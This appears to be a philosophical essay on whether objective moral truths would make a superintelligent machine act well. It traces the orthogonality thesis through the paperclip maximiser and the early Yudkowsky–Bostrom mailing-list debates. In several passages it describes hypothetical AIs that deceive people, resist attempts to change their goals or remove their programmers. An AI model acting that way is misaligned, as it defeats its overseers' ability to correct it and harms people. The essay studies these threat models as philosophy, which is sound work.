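# Objective Morality and Machines That Ignore It

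## The claim, its terms and the argument against it

Metaethics is the philosophical study of what moral claims are. It covers whether a statement such as "torturing people for fun is wrong" can be true at all, what would make it true, and how anyone could find out. Questions about which acts are right and which outcomes are good belong to ordinary ethics.

Some early writers on Friendly AI, the project of designing very capable machines that would benefit people, held two views that can look inconsistent. They thought that moral truths might be as objective as the truths of mathematics, and the same for everyone. They also thought that a powerful machine could turn the world into something with no moral worth. The worry is that if moral truths are objective, a machine far cleverer than any human should discover them, and it would be odd if it then ignored them. By the same reasoning, if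 such a machine could understand everything and still destroy everything good, perhaps there are no objective moral truths.

### The two claims

The first claim is that there are objective, transpersonal moral truths. A statement is objective when it is true or false regardless of what anyone believes, feels or wants. It is transpersonal when it holds for everyone, not only for the speaker or the speaker's group. A statement can have one of these properties without the other. Peanuts are dangerous for someone with an allergy, whatever that person thinks about them, but harmless for someone without one, so the danger is objective but not transpersonal. If an act were wrong only because every human being disapproved of it, its wrongness would be transpersonal but would still depend on what people feel, so it would not be objective.

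The second claim is that a physical system, such as a machine, can steer the world towards states with nothing of moral worth in them. Such states would have none of the features that make the world morally better or worse, such as suffering or friendship. The claim is only about what is possible, so someone can accept it and still think that nobody will ever build such a machine.

It rests on a more general thesis, the decoupling claim. Every system that acts on the world has an optimisation target, meaning the ranking of outcomes in which its actions in fact push the world towards the higher-ranked ones. The decoupling claim is that this target can be independent of any moral truth, even if moral truths exist.

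Neither claim includes the stronger property of being universally compelling, which readers often associate with the word "objective". A truth is universally compelling if every possible mind that understood it would be moved to act on it. It is an objective and transpersonal truth that smoking causes lung cancer, but many people who understand this still smoke. Whether moral truths are universally compelling is a separate question, and most of the dispute depends on the answer.

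### Moral realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true. The first claim is a form of realism, with the further claim that these truths hold for everyone. The main rival views reject different parts of realism. Error theorists agree that moral claims are meant to describe objective facts, but think there are no such facts, so "torture is wrong" is false in much the same way as "a witch cursed the crops." Expressivists think that a person who calls torture wrong is expressing an attitude rather than describing anything. Relativists think moral claims can be true, but only relative to the standards of a culture or a person, so the same sentence can be true when one speaker says it and false when another does.

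Moral realism has more adherents among academic philosophers than its rivals combined. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of their second PhilPapers Survey, from October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, who were either regular faculty in six mainly English-speaking countries or philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. On the metaethics question, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 11.8% gave some other answer.

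A more detailed question went to a smaller group, and PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports answers from 1,024 respondents. Naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are part of the natural world, drew 31.6%. Non-naturalism, which holds that they are a separate kind of fact, drew 26.6%. Constructivism, roughly the view that moral truths are whatever suitably placed reasoners would settle on, drew 20.8%. Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism counts as realism. Expressivism drew 10.6% and error theory 5.3%. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the shares overlap.

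These results do not settle whether realism is true. Most of the people invited did not finish the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers expressly decline to treat majority opinion in philosophy as a guide to the truth. The number still matters in practice, because a warning about amoral machines that made sense only to anti-realists would not persuade most philosophers.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of the second claim is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake) is that there be as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically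 every field. The machine then turns the earth, and after it increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

Paperclips are only an example, and any other goal would do if reaching it left no room for anything that matters. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also gives the examples of a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi for ever.

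In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also writes that a superintelligence could find correct answers to ethical questions more accurately than humans can, in so far as such answers exist and reasoning and evidence can reach them. A few paragraphs later he warns against complacency about which top-level goal people give it. He evidently saw no tension in a machine being skilled at moral thinking while depending on its designers for its motives.

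Readers who do feel a tension may be picturing a very clever person, and people usually have a conscience. Partly for this reason, several writers prefer the term "optimisation process", meaning a system that searches through possible actions and selects those that lead to outcomes high on some ranking. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a founding text of the Friendly AI literature, remarked that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for what he meant. The term doesn't suggest feelings, or even beliefs and desires in the human sense.

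Let U(s) be the number of paperclips in a state of the world s, and let M(s) be how morally good s is. The maximiser estimates how large U is likely to be after each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Realists think that M has correct values that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The decoupling claim is that a system can choose its actions using U, where neither U nor M is part of the other. The machine counts paperclips the same way whether or not M has correct values.

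### The argument that an intelligent machine would be good

The case against the Friendly AI writers' pair of views runs as follows.

1. There are objective moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would motivate the system to act on them.
4. That motivation would prevail over the system's other goals.

Therefore a sufficiently intelligent system would act well. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion, which implies that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible.

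*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blog post, defends the argument and disputes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The post puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and then gives a reason for each further step. A machine capable of taking over the world would need to know mathematics, and if it can work out abstract truths like those, it should be able to work out moral ones. If a fully rational agent saw that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, it would pursue happiness. Built-in desires would not stop it, because humans have overcome some of their evolved desires by thinking about them. The post ends up close to 50% on the orthogonality thesis, a much weaker position than the argument's conclusion.

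It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who puts the intuition behind the argument well. In the usual story, the paperclip maximiser has mastered human moral philosophy because that helps it deceive people, yet it never applies that learning to its own directive. Aaronson finds this hard to take for granted. He doubts that such a machine is likely, but he accepts that it is possible, which is all the decoupling claim asserts.

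A good deal also hangs on the word "intelligent". Bostrom uses it for something like instrumental rationality: skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends, whatever the ends are. The blog post's reply is that instrumental rationality is only a part of a general ability to reason, and that a machine with the general ability would apply it to ends as well. That is a substantive claim about how minds develop, and it could be right. What a defender of the argument cannot do is make it true by definition. Suppose someone reserves the word "intelligent" for systems with reasonable goals. The paperclip maximiser then no longer counts as intelligent, but, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out, its behaviour and its power remain exactly what they were. (Arbital is an online reference work with many entries on AI alignment.)

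### What has to fail

If a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, the argument's conclusion is false. Since the argument is valid, at least one of its four premises must also be false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. Someone who concludes directly from the possibility of such a machine that there are no objective moral facts has rejected the first premise without examining the other three.

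A realist needs to reject only one of the other three premises. The machine might never learn the moral facts, perhaps because nothing in its work leads it to them. It might learn them well enough to pass any examination in moral philosophy but not be moved by them, just as a historian can know all about Greek religion without worshipping Zeus. Or it might feel some pull towards kindness and a much stronger one towards making paperclips. Each of these machines is compatible with every moral question having a correct answer. Because the premises are about all sufficiently intelligent systems, a single possible exception to any of them defeats the argument.

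These possibilities are easy to confuse, and an early exchange shows why they should be kept separate. Yudkowsky (1998), who then expected superintelligent machines to follow whatever morality is objectively correct, was answering an email in which Bostrom doubted this. Bostrom was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is good and bad, but he wrote that whether it would be motivated to act on that recognition was "a different question". He could therefore concede the premise about knowledge and still reject the conclusion.

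In 2012 Bostrom went further and conceded, for the sake of argument, that objective moral facts exist and that fully comprehending them necessarily motivates an agent. He argued that a system might still plan superbly while lacking some faculty that full comprehension requires, so intelligence would not guarantee moral knowledge. He also observed that an agent's standing desires could be strong enough to override whatever its beliefs lead it to want, including any moral motivation.

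If one of the premises about the machine fails, the argument no longer shows that intelligence guarantees goodness, but this does not prove the decoupling claim. A machine that knows nothing of moral truth could still behave well, either because its designers gave it kind goals or by luck. Showing that a system with a worthless goal is possible takes a further argument about how goal-directed systems work.

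The decoupling claim does not depend on anti-realism. An anti-realist can reject the argument against it at the first step, but a realist can reject that argument at any of three other steps. Since the claim can be true on either view, its truth alone gives no reason to abandon realism. If anything, the original warning has more content for a realist, who can say that something of real value would be gone if the universe were turned into paperclips. According to error theory, no state of the world has any objective moral worth, so a universe of paperclips lacks it only in the sense that a flourishing civilisation does too.

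### Two questions and the premise that joins them

One claim is about whether some outcomes are better than others regardless of anyone's attitude, and the other is about what a mechanism does when it runs. Arbital makes the same distinction, describing the orthogonality thesis as a descriptive statement about which agents can exist, which does not imply that all moralities are equally good. On this account, the paperclip maximiser considers only questions of fact, such as how many paperclips a given policy would produce. It can take a person apart for raw material without concluding that human life is worthless, because it considers the worth of human life, if at all, only as a fact about how humans will react. An observer would therefore learn nothing about what is right from watching it.

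The claims conflict only if a further premise connects moral truth with the behaviour of machines. Together, the last three premises of the argument make this connection: any sufficiently intelligent system would know the moral facts, care about them and put them first. A shorter argument builds the connection into the meaning of "right". Arbital coins the name "universalist moral internalism" for the view that, by definition, what is right must motivate any entity that understands it. This is stronger than motivational internalism as philosophers usually discuss it, which holds that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. It is stronger because a machine could perhaps understand human moral talk without making moral judgements of its own.

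Under the universalist definition, a machine that fully understood morality but was not moved by it would be a serious problem for realism, because nothing could then count as right. Some realists may feel that a truth that fails to move a perfectly informed mind is hardly a moral truth. But they need an argument for this, because it does not follow from objectivity alone. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes people who fear that if even one possible mind could never be persuaded that the sky is blue, the colour of the sky must be an arbitrary personal opinion. Hardly anyone would accept that inference about the sky, so those who accept it about morality need to explain what makes moral truths different.

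## How early Friendly AI writers separated intelligence from goodness

Ten years before he wrote about the colour of the sky, Yudkowsky held a view close to the one he criticised there. He thought a superintelligence would find out what is objectively right and do it, so its builders could leave morality to the machine. He defended this view in 1998 and 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would greatly extend human abilities. Bostrom and several other members argued against him, and their dispute produced an early version of the decoupling claim.

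### Externalism and the wager

In December 1998 Alejandro Dubrovsky, a member of the list, asked Yudkowsky why he sought the Singularity, the arrival of minds far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky (1998) answered with a short derivation that assumed that moral questions have unique answers, independent of the observer and of anyone's opinion, and that nobody yet knows what they are. He called these two assumptions "Externalism". The name is unfortunate because externalism in metaethics is the view that someone can judge an act right and have no motivation to do it, whereas Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to act on the moral answers they found.

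Yudkowsky (1999) restated the position more boldly in a January message, *Re: Subjective Morality*. He wrote that asking what to do now is no different in kind from asking for the mass of a particle. Because human instincts have no influence on the answer, he argued, objective morality is probably as strange as quantum physics. When another member complained the next day that every definition of "objective morality" was circular, Yudkowsky suggested "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). He expected superintelligences to make the same choices, or at least to rule out some of the same ones.

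The suggestion that whatever a superintelligence chooses is right fails as a definition, because a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would then be right to take the earth apart. The definition would also make morality depend on what certain minds happen to want, which Externalism denies. The suggestion makes more sense as a prediction that very powerful minds would converge on moral truths that hold independently of them. A month earlier, in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* (1998), Yudkowsky had treated it as a prediction that might fail. He wrote that there would be "a REAL problem" if the minds that follow the Singularity ignored morality, and that he saw no way of finding out except by trying. This worry would make no sense if those minds' choices defined what is moral.

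Yudkowsky did not claim to know that there is an objective morality. He admitted to Hal Finney, another member, that he knew of no good reason why one should exist. His view was that his best course was to act as if it did, and he supported this with a wager. Either at least one goal has some value, or all goals have zero value. Let p be the probability that at least one has value, and let V(a) be the value of an act a. The expected value of the act is then

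p × (the expected value of V(a) if some goal has value) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is zero for every act, so it can't make one act better than another. As long as p is above zero, acts rank the same as they would if p were 1. An agent that chooses by expected value can therefore act as if something matters, however unlikely it thinks this is.

The reasoning so far is sound, but the agent still can't tell what to do, because V is unknown. Yudkowsky next proposed building a superintelligence, which he thought could work out what has value and would then do it. Suppose there are two possible acts and two equally likely hypotheses. If the first hypothesis is true, act A is worth 1 and act B is worth −1. If the second is true, the values are reversed. An agent that can't tell which hypothesis is true expects 0 from either act. An agent that finds out and then picks the better act expects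 1, so there is a case for finding out. But if a superintelligence finds out and does A regardless, because A makes more paperclips, its choice has an expected value of 0, no better than a guess. The wager therefore works only if a superintelligence would know the moral facts and act on them, and it supports neither premise. Yudkowsky assumed a superintelligence would act on them because he didn't see anything else for it to do.

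Other members attacked the wager itself. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that some goals may have value for one agent and none for another. This possibility stays in the sum because some acts would still be better than others, though which ones may depend on the agent. Fabulich wrote that if a machine broke him down for spare parts, the result could be good for the machine and bad for him, and both judgments would be correct. He would then have no reason to support building it.

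Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had "decoupled" his goal system from the concept of objective morality. He meant that the design no longer assumed an objective morality, not that a machine could ignore one. The AI would assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This answers the complaint about the design but removes the original reason for building the machine, since an option that is most correct to the AI may be terrible for everyone else.

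### Where a machine without goals gets its first one

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to go through this reasoning itself. A programmer who gives an AI the goal of happiness starts it with an unjustified assumption. His AI would start with every goal at zero value and reason its way to whatever was worth doing. In September 1998 he had already dismissed as a "coercion" any goal that an AI could not think up by pure logic.

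But a person who considers the wager already wants things, and Yudkowsky's defence of Externalism relied on this. He told Dubrovsky that if there was no objective morality, Yudkowsky himself could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if there were one. A machine with no goals has no such desire. A member who signed as Samael asked why such a machine would want to do anything, and what would stop it from deciding that life is pointless and turning itself off. Yudkowsky answered "Absolutely nothing" and counted this as a safety feature, because an AI whose reasoning went wrong would most likely shut down.

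It is also a serious concession. The wager works by comparing expected values, and a machine will make that comparison only if its design leads it to. A machine that lists its options, scores each one zero and halts has made no mistake in logic and has no false beliefs. To make it search for objective value, its designer has to add a rule that treats the mere possibility of value as a reason to look for it. That rule works as a goal, roughly "do whatever turns out to have value", even if the program doesn't label it as one.

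Fabulich (1998) had raised a similar difficulty. He saw no reason why superintelligence would make a machine abandon its own way of evaluating things for the morally correct one. Even if it has rules for breaking its own rules, it is still following rules, and it judges them by the standards it already has.

Yudkowsky's more technical messages show the designer's influence quite clearly. In *Re: FAQ Additions*, sent in February 1999, he explained to Bostrom how an AI might get started (Yudkowsky, 1999). His example was the heuristic, or rule of thumb, that thinking about any goal helps to achieve it. Applied to the unknown goal from the wager, this heuristic gives the machine something to do, namely to think about what that goal is. But the machine must first contain the heuristic or be able to form it. Yudkowsky even said he would prefer that Bostrom produce any particular goals he wanted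 by adjusting the machine's heuristics and knowledge.

In *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), Yudkowsky imagined two AIs, one with a built-in goal of maximising joy, which he attributed to Bostrom, and one with his own goal system. To make the comparison fair, he linked the unknown goal in his own AI to pleasure and pain, rather than to the usefulness of superintelligence as he usually did. He wrote that the two machines would at first make essentially the same choices. If a designer can link the unknown goal to either pleasure or superintelligence, then the wager does not settle which of them it should be linked to.

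A few hours earlier, Yudkowsky had told the list to forget about objective morality because it made no difference to his case. He wrote that, depending on its architecture and knowledge, an AI might believe in objective morality, subjective morality or whatever its programmers told it, and that it might serve joy or intelligence. He was arguing that an AI needs no initial goals, but this comes close to the decoupling claim.

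Someone could reply that being rational includes looking for what is worth doing, so a machine that halts at a row of zeros is not fully rational. That claim about rationality may be right, but it needs its own argument, and the wager doesn't provide one.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom (1998) disputed that people know nothing about what is right. He suggested that everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. People can use even a few simple truths like this to judge plans for superintelligence. For example, he was fairly sure that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would greatly raise the chances that everyone now alive survives it. Yudkowsky would commit only to a probability of at least 90% that such torture is "not right". He also said that if protecting people now alive really is the moral thing to do, the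 superintelligences could be relied on to see that for themselves.

This prompted the message in which Bostrom distinguished recognising what is good from being motivated by it. He noted that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. This example alone does not settle the matter, because wicked people may be mistaken about morality in ways that a superintelligence might not be. But anyone who believes in such a threshold still has to explain why wickedness would become impossible there. Bostrom thought that the weight a being gives to moral considerations depends on how altruistic it is. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and connect those drives to a moral system that values human survival.

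Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the builders give a machine one set of values and it later discovers that the correct values are different, it might resolve the conflict by getting rid of whoever caused it. Even values that sound safe could have horrible results. A machine told to preserve humans, with too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive forever and forbid them to change, even to relieve their boredom. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start with no particular answers and look for the correct ones.

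These are good reasons to choose a machine's values carefully, but they don't show that a machine given none would turn out well. Bostrom accepted that getting the values wrong could be disastrous, and he suggested safeguards, such as a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other rules by democratic decision. He thought a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have and how they mean it to apply, but that people would still have to define a system that protects them and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. The next day he told another member that if the builders choose the values wisely, superintelligences will not want to hurt anyone and will need no coercion.

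In February he argued to Yudkowsky that if there is an objective morality and machines can think freely, they should discover it and replace whatever default values people have given them. So he asked why Yudkowsky objected to making respect for human rights one of those defaults. Yudkowsky conceded that he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, though he still preferred goals that the machine derived for itself.

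As Bostrom's question suggests, kind default values are at worst unnecessary if intelligence guarantees goodness, but they may be all that protects people if it doesn't. Yudkowsky could resist this only by arguing that defaults do harm, and he did fear that conflicts between built-in goals and derived ones would drive an AI insane. He also argued in *Comparative AI disasters* that a machine redesigning itself might mistake a built-in goal for an artefact of its old design and lose it. This is a real engineering problem, but losing a kind goal doesn't give a machine a good one, so the problem doesn't support the idea that goodness would appear without anyone's help.

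None of this depended on a view about moral realism. Bostrom wrote the same December that if there are any objective truths in ethics, the wrongness of torture for fun is surely one of them, but he said he was not claiming that any exist.

### From objective morality to design

By September 2000, Yudkowsky had come to believe that programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if it turned out that there is no "meaning of life". He noted in *Re: Goals* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that he had not believed this two years earlier. If there was an objective morality, his plan still relied on the AI's own reasoning to lead it to the correct goals.

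Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treats benevolence as something that people have to design. Most of the book-length work is about what kind of goal system would produce this benevolence, which he calls "Friendliness". Part of the design keeps something of Externalism, in that the AI is meant to treat its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. Yudkowsky calls this "external reference semantics" and compares it with two simpler arrangements. An AI that aims at whatever its own concept of Friendliness contains could succeed by rewriting the concept, while one that aims at a fixed description would resist its programmers' attempts to correct a mistake in it.

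An AI with external reference treats what its programmers tell it as evidence. In one example, the AI starts by assigning a 90% probability that something is Friendly. If a programmer then says the thing is unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.9% confident that the programmer is right.

The machine still has to learn about an unknown target, as in 1998, but now its designers have to make it aim at that target and arrange how it will learn. Yudkowsky lists the discovery of objective morality as an example of a "philosophical crisis", a discovery that could break an AI loose from its programmers. Another example is the AI discovering that its programmers deliberately lied. In 1998 he had expected moral discovery to supply all of a machine's goals, but three years later he listed it among the emergencies that designers should prepare for.

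In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky wrote that at sixteen he made a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked, which led him to think that anyone who built a powerful enough self-improving optimisation process could simply let it run. He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. In the essay, he proposed that an AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He considered a grand unifying theory of morality, the same for everyone, quite unlikely, but wrote that his method should find one if it existed.

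Yudkowsky no longer expected intelligence to bring goodness with it, and he had come to doubt that there is a single moral theory for everyone to find. The first view does not require the second, and Bostrom had argued for the first in 1998 without taking a side on objective morality. Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of what "should" means in a series of 2008 posts that culminated in *The Meaning of Right*.

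In 1998 Yudkowsky told Dubrovsky that objective morality is "not different from each intelligent perspective", in effect calling it transpersonal. The messages on Externalism do not use the word "transpersonal", and neither does the abstract of Tarleton (2010), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. The paper defends Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal and recommends a system that discovers what goals people would, on reflection, want such machines to have.

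### Geddes and the value judgements inside problem-solving

Some people on the mailing lists continued to think that intelligence and morality go together. In August 2005 Marc Geddes posted four arguments for this to SL4, a list devoted to the Singularity, in a message titled *Geddes's final hurrah*. He ended each one by claiming to have proved objective morality. He was still disputing Yudkowsky's views in 2008, in an imaginary dialogue between Yudkowsky and a superintelligence.

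Geddes first argues that the laws connecting thoughts with brains are the same for all thinking beings, so cognition, and therefore value, has an objective core. Such laws may well exist, but a law about how minds work does not establish what they ought to pursue. He also argues that a mind needs orderly rules to connect its predictions with its choices, and that such rules would be an objective morality. But "take the action with the highest expected score" is an orderly rule, and it works equally well whether the score counts paperclips or happy children.

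Another argument relies on the free will theorem, in which the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen concluded that if experimenters have some free will, then so do elementary particles. Geddes infers that particles have volition and are therefore moral agents. In the theorem, however, "free will" means only that the past does not determine a response, which has nothing to do with caring about anyone. Murderers are made of the same particles, so being made of them is not enough to make something moral.

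Geddes's best argument starts from a definition of intelligence by Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, as the ability to solve problems with limited computational resources. A mind with limited time and memory can't try every line of reasoning, so it needs heuristics to decide which ones to pursue. According to Geddes, these heuristics are value judgements, like a mathematician's judgement that a proof is elegant. Harder problems have more possible lines of reasoning, so the mind depends more on such judgements. If a mind's IQ were raised past a certain point, he says, value judgements would dominate its problem-solving, and its intelligence would become hard to tell apart from morality.

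Much of this is right. A chess program can't follow every possible game to its end, so it has to score positions and search the promising ones, and a better program usually needs better scores or more search. Those scores are real evaluations, but a position scores well when it is likely to lead to a win. The score measures how useful something is for a given end, not whether the end is worth having.

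The argument uses "value judgement" in two senses. In its early steps, the phrase means judgements about methods, such as which proof to try or which branch of a search to abandon. By the end, it means judgements about outcomes, such as whether people should live or die. Making a mind more intelligent gives it more judgements about methods, and better ones. A paperclip maximiser designing a factory would need excellent judgement about which designs to explore, and it would rate each design by how many paperclips it expected the factory to make. A hospital might use many of the same heuristics to plan its wards.

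The argument is stronger if a machine's values can change as people's do. People often come to value something for its own sake after first valuing it as a means, and many mathematicians care about elegance whether or not it leads to new results. If a machine changed in the same way, its judgements about methods could eventually change its ultimate goals. Whether this happens would depend on how the machine forms and revises its goals, and the new goal need not be a moral one. A machine that came to value elegant proofs for their own sake could still take people apart to build computers that search for more proofs.

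## What it means for morality to be objective in the way mathematics is

Someone who calls morality objective may mean that moral claims are true or false, that nobody's attitudes make them so, that they hold for everyone, or that they would motivate any mind that understood them. The mathematical claim "17 is prime" has the first three properties but not the last. If moral truths are objective in the same way, they could be real and the same for everyone, yet fail to motivate some minds that understand them.

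### Four meanings of "objective"

A statement has a truth value if it is either true or false. "17 is prime" is true because no whole number except 1 and 17 divides 17 exactly. "Torturing someone for fun is wrong" looks like the same kind of statement, and most metaethical theories treat it as one, though the simplest kind of expressivism does not. But a statement with a truth value can be false, as "17 is even" is, and error theorists hold that the statement about torture is false too.

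A fact is objective in the strict sense if it does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The fact that 17 is prime is objective in this sense. Nobody can arrange seventeen pebbles in a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. That was true before anyone could count, and it would stay true if everyone came to believe the opposite. If everyone came to approve of torturing people for fun, a realist thinks it would still be wrong, while a relativist thinks it would be wrong only by our present standards. The wrongness of torture does depend on minds in one way, because suffering is a feeling. But if realists are right, it does not depend on anyone's opinion about whether torture is wrong.

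Arithmetic is transpersonal too, since 17 is prime for everyone. If the wrongness of torture is transpersonal, torture is wrong even when the torturer's own group approves of it. A transpersonal morality can still give people different duties. A parent may have to feed a child when a stranger doesn't, but it is true for both of them that parents have this duty.

To see whether arithmetic is universally compelling, imagine a machine built to collect heaps of nine pebbles. The machine can know that nine is not prime, because it is 3 × 3, and can even use this fact to check its count by laying out each heap in three rows of three. But the fact gives it no reason to stop making heaps of nine. It has made no mathematical mistake, since no theorem of arithmetic is about which heaps to make.

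Mathematics can seem compelling because a proof leaves a careful reader little choice about what to believe. But the pebble machine already has the right belief, and that doesn't stop it from collecting nines.

The example does not show that moral truths also fail to compel. Calling an act wrong normally means counting something against doing it, which is not true of calling a number prime. A realist could therefore claim that moral truths are universally compelling, but the comparison with mathematics does not support that claim.

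### Truths with no place in the physical world

Many people doubt moral realism because they can't identify anything in the world that a moral fact could be. Wrongness has no mass or location, and no instrument detects it, but the same is true of being prime. If that ruled out moral facts, it would also rule out the fact that 17 is prime. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. It shows that an objection to moral facts would count equally against something almost everyone accepts, and concludes that the objection proves too much.

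Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, a summary of his own book, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam as saying that the arguments for anti-realism in ethics and in mathematics are "virtually identical". Putnam complained that philosophers who resist these arguments in mathematics often accept them in ethics.

A companions-in-guilt argument can remove an objection, but it can't show that any moral claim is true. Someone suspicious enough of non-physical facts may respond to it by rejecting mathematical truth along with moral truth. Most people won't go that far, because they are more certain that 17 is prime than of any theory about what facts must be like.

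Derek Parfit, one of the best-known recent defenders of objective morality, held that truths about what we have reason to do have "no ontological implications", a claim Akhlaghi quotes in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truthmaking, and Ontological Cheating*. Parfit meant that such truths do not depend on matching some part of reality, and he took the same view of mathematics and logic. There is no prime number between 14 and 16 because 15 is not prime, and nobody has to search a realm of numbers to establish this. In the same way, Parfit thought, there can be a reason not to torture people without that reason being an extra object.

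T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar position by dividing claims into domains, such as mathematics, natural science and reasons for action. Russell sets out the view in a review of Scanlon's 2014 book *Being Realistic About Reasons*, which has the same title as the book. Each domain has its own standards, and these determine which of its claims are true, provided the claims don't conflict with those of another domain. The claim that a ghost moves the furniture fails this test because it conflicts with physics. The claim that the pain of touching a hot stove is a reason not to touch it conflicts with nothing in science. An essay on the book in The New York Review of Books supports Scanlon's starting point. It describes the search for special facts, modelled on those of natural science, that would make moral and mathematical statements true as "a fairly hopeless enterprise".

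Critics think this makes truth too easy to come by. Russell points out that Scanlon sometimes treats a domain's standards as settling what is true and sometimes as settling only what people are justified in believing, and a justified belief can be false. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, objects that rival moral theories can be equally coherent and fit science equally well. Each theory's claims about its own "goodness" would then be true. McPherson (2010), in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, argues that Scanlon fails to free moral realism of any serious need for metaphysical explanation. Scanlon (2017), in *Normative realism and ontology*, responds to a later group of critics, including Clarke-Doane, by clarifying his view of domains.

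Philosophers of mathematics also disagree about whether mathematical truth requires mathematical objects. Some are realists about truth values, and think that every mathematical statement of a certain kind is either true or false. Others are also realists about objects, and think that numbers and sets exist. Putnam favored truth without objects. *On mathematical realism and the applicability of hyperreals* (2019) reports that he insisted, late in life, that his famous argument from the usefulness of mathematics in science supports the objectivity of mathematics and does not require a separate realm of mathematical objects. Geoffrey Hellman tried to show in detail how this could work. On his account, a statement of arithmetic is true if it would necessarily hold in any structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) questions whether such accounts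 can keep the truth values without the objects. Parfit and Scanlon are therefore comparing morality with one disputed account of mathematics.

Their position fits well with the decoupling claim. If moral truths are not part of the physical world, they can't act on a machine directly. They could affect its behaviour only through something inside it, such as a belief about morality together with a tendency to act on that belief.

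### Proofs and axioms

People can construct proofs in ethics as well as in mathematics, since a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, quotes an objection to the comparison from James Rachels, who asked how anyone could know moral facts when "in mathematics there are proofs" and in morality there are not. But moral reasoning can be as strict as any in arithmetic. If it is always wrong to torture people for fun, and this act is torture for fun, then this act is wrong. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and in mathematics the premises eventually lead back to axioms that nobody has proved.

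Some axioms are not even obvious. Clarke-Doane's *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics* gives the example of the Axiom of Infinity, the claim that an infinite set exists. Much of modern mathematics relies on it, but it is easy to imagine someone doubting it. Clarke-Doane also quotes Whitehead and Russell, who wrote that the reason for accepting an axiom is largely that many nearly certain propositions follow from it and nothing probably false does. People test moral principles in much the same way, by asking whether the principles fit the particular judgements they are most confident about.

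Philosophers disagree about how closely morality resembles mathematics. *The ethics–mathematics analogy* (2019) argues that the apparent differences in proof and in scientific use are either illusory or unimportant. *Morality is not like mathematics* examines arguments for the comparison from John Locke to the present and concludes that the differences matter more than the similarities. Even if the two subjects are equally well supported, they may differ in what follows from their truths.

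### Clarke-Doane on geometry and what to do

Clarke-Doane thinks that anyone who rejects moral realism because moral beliefs are not properly justified should reject mathematical realism too. But he rejects Putnam's view that the two are either both true or both false, because of what happens when people disagree about first principles.

Clarke-Doane's *Objectivity and Evaluation* begins with a question from geometry. If a straight line crosses two others, and the two inner angles on one side add up to less than 180°, must those two lines meet on that side when extended far enough? Euclid's Parallel Postulate implies that they must, but in hyperbolic geometry they need not. Each geometry is consistent if the other is, and most mathematicians no longer ask which is true. Each is true of its own kind of space, and which one describes physical space is a separate question for physics.

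Mathematical pluralism extends this attitude to other parts of mathematics. The Axiom of Choice, for example, implies that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. If the other standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when mathematicians add either the axiom or its negation. A pluralist thinks that some universes of sets satisfy the axiom and others do not, and that all of them exist independently of anyone's opinion. Two people who disagree about the axiom can then both be right, each about a different universe.

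Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic. He imagines a computer that searches for a proof that 0 = 1 from the usual axioms of arithmetic. The computer would either find one eventually or run forever, and it is hard to believe that the outcome depends on which version of arithmetic someone prefers. If it did, there would also be no plain fact about whether any scientific theory is consistent. A moral realist who thinks moral questions have a single right answer should therefore compare them with questions of arithmetic rather than with the Axiom of Choice.

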